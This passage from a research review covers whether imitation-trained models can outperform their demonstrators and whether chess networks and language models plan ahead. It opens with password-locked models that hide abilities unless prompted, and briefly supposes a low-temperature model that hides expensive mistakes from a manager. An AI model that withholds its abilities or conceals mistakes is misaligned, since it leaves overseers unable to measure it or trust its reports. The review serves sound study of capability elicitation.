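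Password-locked models are the closest artificial example. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well on tasks such as coding when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They therefore knew in advance what each model could do, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

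One definition distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt produces such answers without supplying the ability itself, as a prompt containing a bilingual dictionary would for translation. By this definition, Maia-2 at a low rating possesses the ability to play better but doesn't exhibit it.

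On tasks with long answers, further training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. This argument is weaker for Maia-2, because its retrained layers learned from hundreds of positions or more.

Greenblatt and colleagues list reasons why a naturally hidden ability might be harder to recover than one locked behind a password. Whether a model shows an ordinary ability may depend on context in more complicated ways than the presence of a password. The locked abilities may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because the researchers had trained the models to be good at those tasks. Further training worked less well when the examples came from a weaker model. Performance rose above that model's level but stayed below what the password unlocked. If a language model's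 hidden ability exceeded that of any person available to demonstrate the task, training on human examples might likewise recover only part of it.

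## Can imitators outperform the people they learned from, in chess and in language?

An imitation model can outperform everyone it learned from. Chess networks trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower have reached a rating of about 1500, because choosing the most popular move filters out mistakes that few players share. But when most players make the same mistake in a position, the model always makes it, and so does worse there than the players do on average. Language models can also gain by relying on different specialists for different questions, or by combining what the specialists know. Researchers disagree about whether human data limits these gains.

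### Scoring higher than the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and define it by a score. Every action in every situation has a value, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. A policy's overall score, R, is its average value over a set of test situations, counting each action as often as the policy chooses it. If the demonstrators' policies are f₁ to fₖ, a model with policy f transcends them when

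R(f) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

To transcend the group, the model only has to beat the best demonstrator's average, so it can still do worse than some members in particular situations. It doesn't have to be superhuman either, since a model that transcends a group of beginners may lose to every club player.

Faithful copying can't achieve this under the conditions that Zhang and colleagues study. When every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in any situation, the ideal imitator's policy is the plain average of theirs. If the model samples from that policy at a temperature of 1, its score is the average of their scores:

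R(f) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ))/k

A model trained to imitate three players who score 30, 40 and 50 percent on a set of puzzles would score 40 percent, their average. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best player, even with unlimited data.

### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Lowering the temperature to near zero changes this, because the model then always plays the move that the demonstrators play most often, as if they had voted on each move.

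Suppose there are four plausible moves in a position. Each player chooses the best one 40 percent of the time and each of the other three, all blunders, 20 percent of the time. The best move gets the most votes, though not a majority, so the model always plays it.

Now suppose the position contains a trap. The players still find the best move 40 percent of the time, but the other 60 percent of the time they all choose the same blunder. The blunder gets the most votes, so the model always plays it. The table shows how often the model plays the best move in each case.

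| Temperature | Three different blunders | One shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both cases, so the vote's benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes or the same ones, not on their skill.

The players in the example with three blunders could all be the same person, playing the position many times. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single demonstrator who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one, because the vote removes the random moves.

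Different players can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose there are ten types of position, and each of ten players plays perfectly in a different type and chooses randomly among 30 moves in the others. In any given position, one player finds the best move and nine guess, so the best move gets 13 percent of the votes on average and every other move gets 3 percent. A model that always chooses the move with the highest average share would play perfectly in every position and outperform all ten players.

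Real players share some of their mistakes, so Maia's top choice is sometimes the exact blunder a player made. In those positions, lowering the temperature would make Maia more likely to blunder. A model can outperform the players it learned from over a whole game only if lowering the temperature helps more often, or in more important positions, than it hurts.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with 50-million-parameter networks they call ChessFormers. They started with about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained each network only on games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The game text included moves and results but no ratings.

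To measure the ChessFormers' strength, the researchers first rated three levels of Stockfish by having them play several hundred games against Maia networks on Lichess. The ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and it lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 percent against one rated 1000, the highest rating in the first network's training data. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

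The result is less dramatic when the networks are compared with all players on the site, since a rating of 1500 is close to the Lichess average. The networks played better than the players they learned from, but still within the human range.

The ratings also come only from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, which make mistakes unlike a person's. A network that performs at 1500 against them might do better or worse against people. In live games against people, Maia performed above the ratings of the players it had learned from, which is some evidence that imitators can outperform the people they imitate.

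### Where the improvement came from

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the vote improves every move slightly or a few moves greatly. They took 100 games played at the lowest temperature by the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1000. For every move in these games, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same network at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

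The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, from 37.8 to 39.95 percent. In some positions the gain was over 5 points. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from relatively large gains in a small share of positions. This fits amateur chess, where a player usually makes reasonable moves for a while and then loses the game with one blunder.

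The network played the Stockfish engine's top choice 22.6 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6 percent of the time at the lowest temperature. Moves with more votes were more likely to be good, but in most positions the move with the most votes still wasn't the engine's top choice.

### Why one network didn't transcend

The ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. If so, a vote among 1500-rated players would have fewer random errors to remove.

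To check this, they measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Choices varied most in games with the lowest rating limit and least in those with the highest. This agrees with their explanation, but such common positions come mostly from openings and endgames. Middlegame positions, where many of the decisive mistakes happen, are usually unique.

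A simpler explanation is that 1500, roughly where all three networks ended up, may be the limit for a network of this size that has to track the board from a line of text. A larger network, or one given the board position directly, might have outperformed the same players. Maia is some evidence for this, because it is given the board position and played above its demonstrators' level even though they were much stronger than 1500. The two explanations could both be partly right, and three networks aren't enough to separate them.

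An artificial problem in the same study tests diversity more clearly. Five simulated experts each used a different distorted version of the correct rule to sort examples into ten categories. A model trained on their answers outperformed the best expert when the temperature was low and the distortions differed greatly.

Zhang and colleagues expected that people worried about superintelligent AI might cite their work, so they caution that removing errors provides no evidence that a model can find novel solutions that human experts couldn't. In chess, if almost no demonstrator would play a brilliant sacrifice, the model gives it almost no probability, and lowering the temperature makes the model even less likely to play it.

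### Counting votes when an answer has many wordings

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. The models scored higher at lower temperatures, which suggests that voting can remove errors in language too. But the experiment doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because it didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. The test is also well suited to voting, since its answers are usually short phrases from the passage.

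Most questions can be answered correctly in several wordings, so a vote on exact wording can pick a wrong answer even when most writers are right. Suppose 60 percent of writers give the right answer, split evenly among four wordings. Another 20 percent give one wrong answer in identical words, and the rest give various other answers. The wrong answer wins with 20 percent of the vote, against 15 percent for each wording of the right answer.

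In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) identified this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the most probable option as the model's answer. If the correct option is "computer", some of its probability may go to "PC", which means the same thing but isn't on the list. To correct for this, they adjust each option's probability for how likely its wording is in that kind of task generally.

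Splitting probability among different wordings of an answer doesn't always change which answer the model ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it can't when the gap between the two leading options is larger than the total probability of all unlisted wordings. If a model gives the two options 50 and 40 percent and all unlisted wordings together 5 percent, adding those 5 points to the second option brings it only to 45. The example with four wordings doesn't meet this condition, because the gap is only 5 points and most of the probability is outside the two options.

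Language models usually choose one word piece at a time rather than voting on whole answers, so the result can depend on how the right wordings begin. If all four begin with the same word, their votes add up at the first step and the right answer wins. If they begin with different words, their votes are split from the start.

A similar complication affects the ChessFormers, because they write moves one character at a time. Suppose 40 percent of players would move the queen to d4, 30 percent would move a knight to f3, and 30 percent would move a knight to c3. The queen move is the most popular, but both knight moves begin with N, so N is the most likely first character, at 60 percent. At a very low temperature, the network therefore moves a knight. The theory treats each move as a single choice, so it describes these networks only approximately.

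Developers can avoid some of this by sampling many complete answers and counting how many mean the same thing. That is easy when the answer is a number but much harder for an email or a plan, where two versions may agree on the main point and differ on a detail that matters.

Voting also suppresses rare misconduct but makes common misconduct more frequent. Suppose one office worker in a thousand would delete a rival's files. A perfect imitator would delete them about once in a thousand such situations at a temperature of 1, and never at a temperature near zero. But if 60 percent of workers would hide an expensive mistake from their manager, the low-temperature model would hide it every time, making it less honest than the average worker, though still less extreme than the worst ones.

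### Learning from specialists

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising is the voting described above. In selection, the model gives the answer of whoever knows most about the subject. In generalization, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

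The tests used an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Because the names were fictional, the language models couldn't have learned the facts earlier. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training paragraphs.

| | Training data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Many sources whose mistakes differ | Over 80% correct, with 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
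| Selection | Sources who write mostly about what they know | Nearly all correct, with enough experts who each knew as little as 1% |
| Generalization | Varied examples of facts being combined | 34% correct, or over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step |

The denoising result shows that the correct answer can win a vote even when few experts agree on it. With 100 experts, about 20 know any given fact, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. Five experts wouldn't be enough, because on average only one would know the fact and no other expert would give the same answer. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

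Abreu and colleagues doubt that mistakes are usually so varied outside the experiment, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. Selection can still work then, provided experts write more of the text on their subject than everyone else does.

Selection can let a model outperform the people it imitates even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If each writes half of the texts on both subjects, a faithful imitator also scores 60 percent. But if each writes 80 percent of the texts on their own subject, the imitator's accuracy on legal questions is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 percent. Its accuracy on chemistry questions is the same, so it scores 78 percent overall, higher than either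 person.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every demonstrator is equally likely to act in any situation. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence without a vote requires

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is an expert's score on a question and g is that expert's share of the texts on it. In words, the expert who is better on a question also has to be the one who tends to write about it.

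Web text probably meets this condition in many fields, such as contract law, where lawyers write much of the material. It is less likely to meet it in fields where non-experts write a lot, such as diet and investing. Agents face a further difficulty because experts publish a lot about their subjects but seldom record every step of their work. A model may therefore learn which expert's statements to repeat without learning how that expert does the work.

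The selection experiment is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions than it seems. Abreu and colleagues report that they gave each simulated expert false beliefs at random. The experiment therefore shows that specialization helps when everyone knows very little, but it doesn't test whether specialization helps when most non-experts believe the same falsehood.

### Combining what different people know

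Generalization comes closest to producing new knowledge. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film's screenplay, and another knows which award that screenwriter won. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that learned from both might produce the answer.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on the individual facts and 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. They then asked it questions that required facts from two different experts. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a method that guesses from simple associations. Describing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37 percent.

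The model could recall nearly all of the individual facts, so its trouble was in combining them. When the researchers let it name the screenwriter before the award, it answered more than 60 percent of the questions correctly. Writing the intermediate step splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer, so Abreu and colleagues classify this as selection rather than generalization.

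They also explain why a model might learn to combine facts. With enough combined examples, memorizing each one takes more room than storing the individual facts and a general method for linking them. If training favors simpler solutions, the model should then learn the general method. The experiment had 80,000 combined examples and only about 54,500 individual facts, so it probably had enough, but the model still got most of the questions wrong. Real training evidently doesn't find the simplest solution as reliably as this explanation requires.

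People have left a huge number of combinations of human knowledge unexplored, and a model that has read all of that knowledge could outperform every individual without making any new observations. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which means acquiring abilities that aren't in the sources in any form.

### Does predicting people require more ability than being one?

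Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that nothing in the training objective limits a model trained on human text to the level of the people who wrote it. Some people expect such a model to stop improving at about that level.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author can easily choose two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which no person can do when the numbers are large enough. Scientific papers pose a similar problem. The researchers ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model would have to work out the result in advance to predict it with confidence.

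Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress who can guess exactly which mistakes someone will make and then play that person convincingly. She isn't as prone to mistakes as the person is. A system can therefore act like an ordinary human while being much more capable. Maia-2 is a modest example, since it represents threats that it doesn't respond to when imitating low-rated players.

A long reply to the post accepts that human ability isn't a limit but rejects the post's reasoning. It argues that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that doing this perfectly would be just as impossibly hard. In practice, how a system uses its limited resources matters more. A model gains very little from learning to factor large numbers for a few rare web pages, so it will probably use its capacity for more common patterns. The reply adds that many people try to predict winning lottery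 numbers, but the difficulty of this task is very little evidence of their abilities.

A variation on rock-paper-scissors illustrates the same objection. Suppose each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard, but a program trained to play it would win a third of the time.

Yudkowsky answered that he was only refuting the claim that copying human text can't make a system smarter than the text. Another commenter said that people and models differ in practice because developers keep modifying models to improve their predictions, while nobody operates on a person's brain after every wrong guess.

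Yudkowsky's argument rules out a strict limit at the ability of the people being imitated, because more ability can always reduce the error further on some text. It doesn't show how far actual training will go, which depends on how much of the remaining error a model can remove with its data and computing power. In chess, the weak players' moves that Maia-3 still fails to predict may be mostly unpredictable. If so, training on those moves wouldn't reward greater ability.

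Another reply concerns how a model gets its useful answers. It might forecast an election directly from patterns in the news, or it might predict how a careful analyst would reason about the election and then give the analyst's conclusion. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning matters more than Yudkowsky's argument implies. A model with unlimited ability wouldn't need to copy it, but AI could become very powerful long before that point.

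### Asking for a better author

Predicting people better doesn't automatically give better answers. A perfect predictor of 1000-rated players, sampled at temperature 1, plays like a 1000-rated player. To get stronger play from it, a user has to change what it predicts.

Conditioning means giving a model a description of the desired result, for example by entering a higher rating into Maia-2 or asking a language model to continue a text by a leading scientist. An earlier system, Decision Transformer, learned from recorded attempts at a task and their scores. Zhang and colleagues say that a user can ask it for a high score and get a better performance than any in its training data.

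Outperforming people by imitating them may be harder in text than in chess. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues have pointed out that a model asked for research better than any human could write has to predict where such research would come from. The most plausible author may be an advanced AI system, in which case the model would be imitating its own prediction of how that system behaves. The model could then lack the restraint that people show, because it would no longer be imitating the people in its training data.

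### Copying a player without copying how the player improves

Byrnes sees a different limit, which is that a ChessFormer copies how its demonstrators played but not how they learned. A person can study for years and improve from a rating of 1000 to 2000, but a ChessFormer rated 1500 will still be rated 1500 after a million games, because its parameters don't change after training.

Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, which improved through self-play. Training another network to copy AlphaZero's moves at a particular stage is easy. But suppose someone stops AlphaZero at a rating of 2500, trains a new network on a complete record of its progress from beginner to that level, and then freezes the new network's parameters. He is confident that the new network would not continue improving to 3500 by itself.

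The researcher debating Byrnes at first agreed that it would fail, but changed his answer when he learned that Byrnes meant to include future imitation methods. He thought a good enough imitator could keep improving if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did. Because people learn, he thought an imitation that stayed faithful over a long enough time would have to learn too.

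Another participant argued that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in writing. It would list a position with an estimate of its value, write out the positions that might follow, and revise the estimate. The model's parameters would also change to incorporate the revised estimates. Byrnes doesn't object to that in principle, but he says the result is no longer a pure imitator, so an argument that pure imitation is safe doesn't apply to it.

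Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, extends the claim to language models. In a discussion of the post, he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks as input. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the textbooks' ideas to solve problems beyond what the books cover.

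His argument is based on the number of steps a model can take in sequence. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word piece, and information can't pass from a later layer back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person who has studied for a month already knows the earlier concepts when they read the next chapter. A model whose parameters haven't changed has to work up from the first concept every time it produces a word piece.

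One commenter replied that the model can get around this limit by writing. A conclusion reached in the last layer can be written down and fed into the first layer at the next step. The model could also try several explanations suited to it and keep those that help. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model within its fixed number of layers, notes can't either.

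His answer assumes that there are too few layers for any possible explanation, which is the point in dispute. Good notation can compress a long chain of ideas into something a reader grasps quickly, and nobody in the discussion knew how much compression a model would need. Byrnes notes that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Successful research by models trained with rewards wouldn't settle the question, because that training changed their parameters according to results.

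The commenter also doubted that the limit would matter much for automating AI research, because pre-training already gives models the established concepts of statistics, programming and machine learning, and plenty of useful work remains that needs no new ones. Even if Byrnes is right about frozen imitators, such a model could still outperform each of the people it learned from at any task that requires only a new combination of existing ideas.

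## Do chess networks look ahead, and does this hold for models of human players?

Leela's chess network looks ahead in at least some positions. Without any external search, it represents the move it will make after its opponent's reply, and when researchers block that information, it often misses the best first move. Leela learned from a search program rather than from people, and no published study appears to have run the same tests on Maia, Allie or any other model of human players. Language models can plan a few steps ahead before they write anything. They can write out longer plans, but the deeper parts of those plans may have little effect on what they do.

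### How Leela uses a future move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and five colleagues studied Leela's policy network, the part that gives each move a probability. Even without external search, this network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Each of its 15 layers represents the 64 squares separately, so researchers can examine what the network stores about each square.

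The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't foresee the rook move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and that a smaller, weaker version of Leela doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough in such positions. They guessed that Leela stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land, and tested this with a technique called activation patching:

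1. They ran the network on a puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct move.
2. They ran it on an altered position, with one piece added, removed or moved. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activity on one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position.

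If the correct move became much less probable in the last step, the replaced activity must have contained information that Leela needed.

The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Replacing its activity in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The researchers also replaced the activity on the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50 percent to 37 percent.

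The order in which squares matter across the layers also fits look-ahead. In the example, the altered square matters most in the early layers, the rook's square h4 in the middle layers, and the knight's square g6 in the late layers. The network seems to process the board, compute something about the checkmate, and then use that result to choose the knight move.

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information back from the third move to the first. The head contains 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information passes between them. Jenner and colleagues set only the number that lets information pass from the third move's square to the first move's square to zero. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Setting the other 4,095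 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The researchers identified 78 other heads, out of the network's 360, that follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The result is hard to explain as recognition of a familiar pattern, because it suggests that Leela works out what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet.

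The researchers also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random parameters. High accuracy was possible because the sample included only puzzles that had one best line of play and that Leela had solved.

The evidence from Jenner and colleagues is strongest for one kind of look-ahead, along a single line of play, in difficult tactical positions. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 percent of their puzzles, the second move landed on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. This happened in only 47 percent of the puzzles they started with, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The researchers also didn't work out Leela's full method or test whether it compares different lines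 of play, which they would call search.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same techniques to longer puzzles. Disrupting the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. For one type of seven-move puzzle, a probe predicted the seventh move's square better than a probe on a random network did, though its accuracy was low. The seventh move is Leela's fourth, counting the one it has to choose, and seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead.

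The effects depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, disrupting any single head had little effect. The same pattern appeared later in a line. For example, if the opponent captured on the third move's square, the fifth move's square became especially important. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances rather than a separate rule for each future move.

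A single general search procedure would work regardless of which squares the moves used, so these results fit a collection of partial methods better. Patching can miss a computation that is spread over many parts of the network, so a weak effect doesn't rule out look-ahead. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. Leela must therefore use information about both lines.

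The layer-12 head passed information back within each line but not between the two lines. This suggests that Leela may evaluate the lines separately and that they compete only in the final output. A drop in the probability of one move raises the probability of the other even if Leela doesn't compare them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100 percent.

### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

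Look-ahead can work normally without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favors the correct move but the final output favors another.

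The correct line ends in checkmate in almost half of the forgotten puzzles and involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of them. Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. A second output of the same network estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles it rates the position after the correct move above the one after Leela's move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, versus 90 percent for solved puzzles. A failure to look ahead therefore doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

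The researchers instead attribute the forgetting to a learned tendency toward safe play, meaning moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. Leela's late layers favor such moves more than its middle layers do. When the researchers altered the activity in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes.

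This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, so almost any push toward aggressive play could help, whether or not Leela had already computed the solution. With the change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so in those cases the change did more than bring out an answer that an earlier layer had favored.

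A tendency toward safe play is usually useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670. The preference for safe play probably comes from ordinary games, where giving away a piece is normally a mistake, and carries over to the rare positions where it isn't.

Maia-2 at a low rating also represents threats that its moves don't address, but in its case this is because training rewarded it for predicting weak moves. Leela's training, by contrast, would have favored the correct move in the forgotten puzzles, as Sandmann and colleagues confirmed by running the search that supplies its training data.

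### What these networks were trained to predict

Leela's policy network learns to imitate a tree search. During self-play, the search visits promising moves most often, and training moves the policy toward the share of visits that each first move received. If 600 of a search's 800 visits began with move A and 200 with move B, the target would be 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B. The version of Leela in these studies learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

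This kind of training directly favors look-ahead. The visits depend on what happens several moves later, so a network that can compute some of those consequences will predict the visits better.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their searchless network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves, so it isn't a model of human players. The training positions came from 10 million games between people on Lichess, but the network never learned which moves those people chose. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this network may also look ahead, since its design and strength are similar to Leela's, but they didn't test it.

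| Network | Source of the positions | What it learns to predict | Does a search program supply the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Self-play | How often a tree search visited each move | Yes |
| Searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues | Human games | Stockfish's evaluation of each move | Yes |
| Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 | Human games | The move a person made | No |
| Allie | Human games | A person's move, thinking time and resignation | No |

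The evidence from Leela shows that a network can learn look-ahead when it imitates a planner. Whether a network also learns look-ahead when it imitates people depends on how much people plan and how much of that planning the network needs to reproduce to predict their moves.

### How far ahead people plan

People plan ahead in board games. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research by Bas van Opheusden and others on four-in-a-row, a game played on a 4-by-9 board. People looked about four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and more experienced players looked further. Other research suggests that people new to a game simulate it quickly and don't look far ahead.

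Nobody can observe people's plans directly, so Van Opheusden and his colleagues estimated how far ahead people plan by fitting a model of search to their choices. That model predicted the choices better than one that considered only the position right after the player's own move. If the same is true in chess, a network trained to predict human moves would also do better by computing some of what the players foresaw.

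However, Maia might need less look-ahead than Leela, because many of its training games were fast and amateurs often overlook winning moves. A network can correctly predict an oversight without finding the move the player missed.

Suppose a strange-looking sacrifice wins by force, and a network without look-ahead gives such moves a 1 percent chance. If 5 percent of weak players find the sacrifice, correcting the estimate to match lowers the average cross-entropy in that position by only about 0.04. If 60 percent of strong players find it, the correction lowers cross-entropy by about 2.1, roughly fifty times as much. Training on weak players might therefore produce little look-ahead, while a single network that has to predict players of every strength would benefit much more from look-ahead.

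A network may also use look-ahead to predict some mistakes. For example, a player may take a pawn after checking that the opponent can't recapture, but miss a knight fork one move later. To predict this move by calculation, a network has to work out that the pawn can't be recaptured and leave out the fork. But it could make the same prediction if it had only learned that players at this level take undefended pawns.

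McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues found that adding tree search to Maia made it worse at predicting human moves. This doesn't show that Maia lacks look-ahead, because the search may have calculated further than the players did or corrected mistakes that Maia had predicted accurately. The researchers also trained Maia to predict who would win, and information about future moves is useful for that too.

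Even if a model of human players looks ahead, it may do so only to predict what a player will do. Finding look-ahead would not settle whether it also leads an imitator to pursue outcomes.

### Indirect evidence from models of human players

Monroe and colleagues broke the activity of two Maia-3 layers into features and described what each one responds to. One feature marks a square where the player's knight could give check, and another marks a square where a pawn could advance to attack a bishop. Maia-3 therefore represents possible next moves and their immediate effects. This is a very short form of look-ahead, since it doesn't include the opponent's reply or the player's move after that. The descriptions don't show how much these features affect Maia-3's choices.

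Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 for features of the current board, and Litman measured which layers of Maia-3 affect a move. Neither study tested whether the network represents future moves.

In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, GPT-3.5, which learned from text, found the full solution to 66.5 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, while AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1 percent without search. A program that chose only natural-looking moves would probably do much worse, so this is some evidence that GPT-3.5 looks ahead. But GPT-3.5 may have learned from engine games or published puzzle solutions as well as ordinary human games, and a network can sometimes solve a puzzle by recognizing a familiar tactic.

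### A direct test on Maia-3

Maia-3 is the best candidate for a direct test because, like Leela, it represents each square separately. Researchers could replace its activity one square at a time, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. Allie would need a different version of the test because it reads a sequence of moves.

The experiment would need several changes to suit a model of human players:

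- **Positions.** Researchers could use positions where a large version of Maia-3 correctly predicts a strong player's move and a small version doesn't. They should include quiet moves and ordinary exchanges as well as sacrifices.
- **Earlier moves.** Maia-3 receives seven earlier positions, which would no longer match the board after an alteration. Jenner and colleagues solved this problem for Leela by retraining it to use only the current position.
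- **The expected line.** A human player may plan for a natural reply that isn't the best one. The test should therefore look for the line that Maia-3 predicts people will play, and compare it with the engine's line in positions where the two differ.
- **Rating.** Researchers could keep the position the same and change only the rating. If Maia-3 imitates human planning, the third move's square should become more important as the rating rises.
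- **A comparison network.** A second network with the same design should learn from the same positions, with Stockfish's best moves as the answers. Any difference in look-ahead would then come from the choice of demonstrator.

If disrupting the expected third move changed Maia-3's prediction as much as it changes Leela's, imitating people would be enough to produce look-ahead. A null result would be harder to interpret, because even Leela showed only weak effects in some types of puzzle. If the tests found look-ahead in the comparison network but not in Maia-3, the test design would be a less likely explanation for the null result.

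### Planning before the words appear

A language model can look ahead internally, within the single pass through its layers that produces the next token. It can also write out a plan and read it back in later passes. Leela looks ahead within a single pass.

The best-known example of look-ahead in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

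The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the evidence from Leela, because in both cases changing the representation of something in the future changed what the model did first. But rhyme is a favorable case for planning, since the last word of a line limits all the words before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting human text was enough to produce the planning.

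In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can plan within one pass. Each puzzle has a central point with several branches of equal length. The model receives a list of the connections and the last point on one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the center, so the model has to trace the connections. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and rewarded only the final answer.

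| Model and conditions | Longest branch on which it beat random guessing |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 steps |
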